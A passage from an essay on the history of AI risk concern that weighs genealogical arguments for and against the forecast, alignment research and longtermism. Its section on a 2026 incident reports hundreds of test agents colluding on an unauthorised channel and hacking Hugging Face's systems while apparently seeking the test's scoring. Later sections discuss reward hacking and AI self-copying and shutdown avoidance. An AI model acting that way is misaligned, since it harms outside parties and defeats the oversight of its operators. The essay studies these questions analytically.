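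LeCun knew the same research and was not persuaded. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals, and that engineers have no reason to build this drive into machines. Omohundro's chess robot is meant to counter this argument, because it seeks power without any such drive. LeCun thinks engineers can prevent this by giving machines suitable objectives and limits and refining them over time, as they did with the safety of jet engines. He also doubts that current systems are near human intelligence, since they learn mostly from text and lack a good model of the physical world. He left Meta, his employer when the article appeared, at the end of 2025 and still held this view in September 2026, when the French magazine Alliancy reported him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level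 intelligence. This weakens the suspicion a critic might have that he was defending his employer.

### The Hugging Face incident

By 2026 both sides had evidence as well as arguments. In July, OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on hacking tasks. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents were probably responsible. In August OpenAI published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an independent investigation.

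METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. This is close to what Wiener feared, since the agents pursued a score by means that the people who set the test did not want. The episode also supports Gebru and Torres's argument that companies cannot adequately test systems with so many possible uses. Gebru and Torres could accept every fact in METR's account and still blame the company for building such agents at all.

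The July attack was still far from the kind of catastrophe Bostrom describes, which would require machines to keep power against people trying to take it back and to do irreparable harm. The agents attacked one company's computers, and investigators could later read their messages and reconstruct what they had done. The agents had also been assigned hacking tasks, which makes the attack less surprising. But it did show that many agents can cooperate against their operators' wishes and that the operators may be slow to notice.

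A test published in the same month, however, suggests that AI agents could not yet do research as well as people, which Good's intelligence explosion would require. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and companies have released stronger models since.

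## What a history of AI risk concern could and could not support

Some writers have used history to support AI risk concern and others to discredit it, but nobody seems to have applied the tests that Williams and Queloz proposed, so no critic has yet examined the applications below.

The nearest thing to a vindicatory history is Thomas Moynihan's account of the idea of human extinction. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, Moynihan (2020) calls the idea one of the most important discoveries humans have made. In *Existential risk and human extinction*, he traces it to the study of the Earth's violent past, the study of humanity as a single population, and the mathematics of probability. The fossil evidence, at least, is truth-tracking, since Georges Cuvier would not have found the bones of vanished animals if none had vanished. But fossils show only that humanity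 could become extinct from some cause. AI enters Moynihan's timeline through speculation, such as I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, without evidence comparable to Cuvier's fossils. Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer, also had no such evidence when he suggested in 2000 that a machine told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, might turn the solar system into computing equipment, people included.

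Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, answers Moynihan with a subversive history. He complains that Moynihan's 424-page book never uses the word "eugenics", although several thinkers Moynihan admires were eugenicists. Harper says he wants today's researchers to face this past, not to portray them as villains. *Against TESCREALISM* argues that Émile Torres, who traces the concern to eugenics, commits the genetic fallacy. It jokes that by this reasoning anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too, but this works only against an argument that relies on ancestry alone.

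The two sides often argue about different things. AI risk concern includes a forecast, which may be true or false, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It also relies on concepts such as "alignment" and "existential risk", and supports the practice of safety research. Some of its supporters believe that the far future should take priority. A history might support one of these without supporting the others.

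### The forecast

A list of eminent people who feared intelligent machines is good evidence only if they came to the fear separately and by methods likely to lead to the truth. Most of the later writers on the usual list, which runs from Samuel Butler to Nick Bostrom, had read or worked with earlier ones, so they did not come to it separately. Other Victorians had the same idea as Butler. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) describes several authors who began applying Darwin's theory to technology almost as soon as he published it. But these authors all drew on Darwin. His theory was a good starting point, but they extended it from animals to machines themselves, and they could all have made the same mistake in doing so.

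The arguments for concern about AI risk are more independent of one another than the people who made them. Norbert Wiener worried about badly chosen goals, and I. J. Good about machines that design better machines, so someone could refute Good's argument without refuting Wiener's. Readers who can follow these arguments should judge them directly, and will learn little more from their history. The history matters more to people who cannot assess the arguments and have to rely on who believes them.

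Many of those people first met the idea in stories. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, says the danger was "first recognized in fiction", by Butler and the Czech writer Karel Čapek. The word "recognized" implies that the danger is real. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks such stories spread because they always find a worried or fascinated audience, and lists earlier ones, including Pandora, Frankenstein and the Y2K computer bug. If he is right, people would fear intelligent machines whether or not the machines were dangerous. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly argues that fiction shapes expectations about AI, and points out that steam engines and nuclear energy also aroused existential fears.

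Tracing fear of AI to the cinema undercuts the fear of someone who has only seen the films. It does less to weaken Wiener's argument, although Wiener illustrated it with a story. Pinker complains that people who imagine disasters give machines the psychology of an aggressive male ape. The machine in Minsky's example has no such psychology, but it kills everyone while working on a mathematical problem. A critic still has to show what is wrong with that argument, because tracing a different fear to the cinema does not refute it.

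Sceptics' beliefs about AI risk also have causes. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses arguments about AI risk made on Lex Fridman's podcast. Two speakers attributed fear of AI to fiction and culture, and one attributed it to men's anxiety about their status. Six said that complacency and denial were delaying work on safety. Both kinds of explanation may be true of some people, but neither helps a listener decide whether AI is dangerous.

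Selective memory also affects both sides. Supporters remember Good's warning more readily than his mistaken date. Pinker lists warnings that he thinks came to nothing, but some warnings come to nothing because people act on them, as programmers did when they spent years correcting software before 2000. To find out how reliable such warnings are, a historian would need a list of all of them, including those that people acted on in time, and another list of reassurances that turned out to be wrong. Even then, nobody would be alive to record a warning of extinction that came true, so we would find only failed ones whether such warnings were usually sound or usually silly. This problem does not apply to warnings of smaller catastrophes, because survivors could record the ones that came true.

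Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Moynihan and shares his concern about extinction, admitted that Moynihan's history was "so convenient for me". Moynihan had told him that earlier generations ignored the risk because they held a strange view of nature, so Wiblin did not have to wonder whether they had a good reason. Wiblin says the number of quotations in Moynihan's book eventually persuaded him. That is a sensible way to deal with a convenient belief, but the quotations only show what earlier people thought about extinction. They don't show whether those people would have been wrong to dismiss the risk from AI.

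Money can make agreement look more widespread than it is. If one foundation funds ten institutes that all warn about AI, someone who counts ten warnings may be counting the foundation's judgement ten times. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* makes a similar point about expertise, that any number of experts with the same biases are a poor substitute for evidence. But the foundation may have chosen the institutes because their arguments were good, and sceptical experts can share biases as well. Commercial motives are just as hard to interpret. A company may exaggerate the danger to make its product seem powerful, or play it down to reassure customers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) attributes the divide between researchers who study present harms and those who study existential threats partly to money and competition, but describes this explanation as simplistic on its own.

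A 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may have caused the others' concern or resulted from it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives some evidence that learning can change how concerned people are. Eighty-nine people answered the same questions before and after an event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. But the audience chose to come and was already worried, and a skilful speaker might have moved the newcomers just as far towards a false conclusion.

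Learning how closely these people are connected therefore undercuts someone's belief in the forecast if she holds it only because many clever people do. It does not weaken other reasons for believing the forecast, such as an argument she has checked herself or the behaviour of actual systems. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes norms that would help here, because researchers would have to publish their materials so that outsiders could challenge their claims and repeat their experiments, which would make it matter much less who paid for the work.

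### Whether sceptics had reason to change their minds

Williams's test is whether holders of the old outlook had reason to see the change as an improvement. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio seem to have had such a reason. Both already took the abilities of AI systems as evidence of how soon human-level AI would arrive, so when language models surprised them, by their own standards they had to revise their estimates.

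That covers only half of the change. Someone who learns that powerful AI is coming sooner has reason to worry more only if they think it would be dangerous. Bengio had set aside the arguments for danger only because he thought them premature, so he could take them up again without adopting a new standard. But someone who had rejected those arguments could accept the same news about timing and look forward to powerful AI.

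Yann LeCun, who trusts engineers to give machines safe objectives, is close to that person, though he also doubts the news about timing. In Srinivasan's terms, the change passes the weak version of Williams's test, because some earlier sceptics had reason to make it, but may fail the strong version, which requires that every rival had reason to. Still, LeCun shares an aim with his opponents, as the duke did not with the liberals. He wants machines that do what people intend, and he agrees that their behaviour is evidence. The attack on Hugging Face therefore counts to some extent against his view by his own standards. He can reply that jet engines also failed before engineers made them safe.

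Such shared standards can still leave people far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 paper *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts who spent eight weeks trying to understand each other. Over that time, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that their changes had nothing to do with the discussions. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement probably did not come from ignorance of the other side's case.

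The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants were thinking of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The disagreement resembles Thomas Kuhn's description of scientists who share values but apply them differently. The two groups were also closer than their figures for 2100 suggest. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and large falls in population or well-being, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

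By their own standards, these sceptics did not have enough reason to change their minds in the spring of 2023, and no vindicatory history can show that they did. But they also said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would make them more concerned. One of the most informative questions the groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would report, by 2030, that an AI system had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding being shut down. A positive answer would worry the sceptics, and a negative one would reassure the concerned group. The attack on Hugging Face is a demonstration of this general kind, though not the finding they described, so a consistent sceptic should now be somewhat more worried. Noema's sceptical article *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* likewise describes checkpoints on the way to extinction that would show when the risk deserved priority.

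Even if all the sceptics changed their minds, their agreement might be weaker evidence than it seemed. Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds, so a few early converts could bring in many more without any new evidence about AI. The institute also found its concerned participants through effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, so these participants may not be typical of experts who worry about AI.

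### Overseeing machines that nobody can see into

The concepts and practice of AI safety cannot be vindicated by a correct prediction, since people might predict a danger correctly and have no useful way of dealing with it. They need a pragmatic genealogy. Imagine a port where a machine decides which ship unloads next. The dockers told it to keep the queue short, and it has learned to make ships wait outside the harbour, where the instruments do not count them. A genealogy modelled on Queloz's argument would go like this:

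1. The dockers depend on a machine that plans faster than they can check, and they cannot see how it reaches its plans.
2. They therefore need to find out whether it is doing what they want before a mistake becomes costly.
3. They could do so if they distinguished what they told the machine to do from what they wanted, tested for differences between the two, and kept a way to stop it.
4. They already know how to check samples of an apprentice's work and set him problems to which they know the answer.
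5. So they have reason to develop this distinction and these tests.
6. People today depend on capable AI systems whose workings they cannot see.
7. So they have some reason to keep their nearest equivalents, the concept of alignment and research on how to achieve it.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes alignment as making AI systems behave as people intend, which is what the dockers want. The field began with a much larger worry, existential risk. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces its history from Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on that risk to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned the worry into five technical problems. One was reward hacking, in which a machine scores well without doing what its designers wanted, like the one at the port. Another was scalable oversight, or how to supervise work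 when people cannot check all of it. Nietzsche said a practice can outlive its first purpose and acquire others. A port manager who thinks Bostrom's fears are absurd still has reason to want both problems solved, and would even if a eugenicist had been the first to describe them.

Nicholas Smyth would look for a continuity failure in the sixth step, and for many systems he would find one. A spam filter's workings may be hidden, but anyone can open the folder and see what it has caught. The step is much easier to defend for AI agents that work by themselves. Hugging Face had already disclosed an attack when OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Particular research programmes also need checking, because methods designed for a machine with one fixed goal may not suit a language model that takes new instructions every minute. If researchers learned to read a system's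 reasoning reliably, they would have less need for other tests.

The genealogy also doesn't support the forecast that machines may kill everyone, because the worst outcome at the port is an expensive delay. The dockers' need supports research on oversight, but a supporter who wants to justify research specifically on extinction has to defend that forecast separately.

Other practices might meet the need as well or better. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that engineers already have a science of safety, developed from disasters in other complex systems, and that AI researchers wrongly assume they must invent a new one. It attributes accidents to interactions among machines, staff, rules and commercial pressures, and rejects talk of risk "from AI" as though AI were a disaster in itself. A safety engineer at the port would ask who chose the measure of the queue and whether the dockers could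 overrule the machine. The genealogy supports her work as much as it supports alignment research. The two may be converging, since *Studying People to Study AI* reports that AI safety researchers have responded to critics by taking up governance and the safety of whole systems.

So far the dockers both use the machine and suffer from its mistakes. Outside the model, the users and the people harmed are often different. A company may be satisfied with a system that screens job applicants as the company intended, but an applicant it rejects unfairly has no reason to be pleased that the system is aligned with the company. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on AI safety and anti-Black racism, makes this complaint about the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish. These frameworks specify which catastrophic risks oblige a company to act, and the paper argues that their logic has no place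 for the harms it is concerned with. Defenders can reply that human extinction would kill the rejected applicant too. That gives her a reason to support some safety research, provided the forecast is sound, but not to accept unfair treatment in the meantime.

"Existential risk" needs a separate defence. The concept helps people compare asteroids, pandemics and AI as possible disasters from which nobody could recover. *Endgame Philosophy* objects that Bostrom is too attached to his own terms. A search of the academic database JSTOR finds just over 100 results for "existential risk", but 66,809 for "human extinction" and 43,926 for "genocide", and the chapter criticises existential risk researchers for neglecting work on preventing genocide. A concept can leave out genocide without implying that it matters less, just as the concept of a flood leaves out fires. But if funders and researchers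 look only for work labelled "existential risk", they will miss people who know a lot about how human beings come to destroy one another.

### Putting the far future first

Nietzsche asked what living by a value does to people, and to which people. For longtermists, much of the effect comes from a calculation. global dis:connect, a research centre in Munich, quotes Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point has an expected value a hundred billion times that of a billion human lives. The reduction is 10^-20 and the expected benefit is 10^20 lives, so the calculation requires about 10^40 expected future lives. With that many future lives, doubling the life of everyone now alive would be worth less than a reduction in risk too small for anyone to detect.

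Critics say that longtermism harms people who need help now. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says that large hypothetical numbers draw attention away from immediate harms that are harder to quantify, and let people avoid democratic arguments about difficult trade-offs. This is the right kind of criticism because it is about effects, but it needs evidence of what would have happened otherwise. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* says that groups affiliated with effective altruism came to direct more than $400 million a year. That figure includes money for the world's poor, so it does not show how much longtermism diverted. Finding that out would require tracking particular donors to see whether they gave less to the poor after they became longtermists.

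Harper's history can help to answer Nietzsche's question if we read it as evidence of what a value has done, not of where it came from. In 1936 the biologist Julian Huxley warned that humanity would gradually destroy itself unless it adopted eugenics. A few years earlier, in the same lecture series, a doctor named Charles Bond had told the audience that they should welcome the extinction of the "degenerate race". Such men used the survival of humanity to justify contempt for living people, but the harm also depended on their false beliefs about heredity. The history gives longtermists a reason to be suspicious when anyone proposes to sacrifice a particular group for the sake of the species, but it does not show that every attempt to protect the species requires such a sacrifice.

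Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, gives a different account of what the priority does, calling effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. She argues that its leaders replaced talk of a wonderful technological future with talk of safety to make the older transhumanist project respectable. If the priority works this way, people drawn in by safety should tend to become transhumanists. Brennan says it is not unusual for effective altruists to worry about AI without being transhumanists, which counts against Gleiberman's account, though a survey would be better evidence than either writer's impression. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition* calls it farcical to equate transhumanism with eugenics but admits that some proposals for a safer future could increase inequality.

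The same question applies to people who give the far future little weight, since their attitude benefits anyone who profits from a risky technology now and leaves others to live with the results. Longtermists can say that they defend the one group that cannot defend itself, because future people cannot vote or sue. But future people are also unable to dismiss those who claim to speak for them. Nietzsche's priests gained power by explaining to the suffering what their suffering meant, and someone who claims to represent 10^40 people whom no one can consult has a similar advantage in an argument.

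Not everyone who prioritizes AI risk needs that number. If a catastrophe could come within decades, it would kill people who are already alive, and ordinary concern for them is reason enough to try to prevent it.
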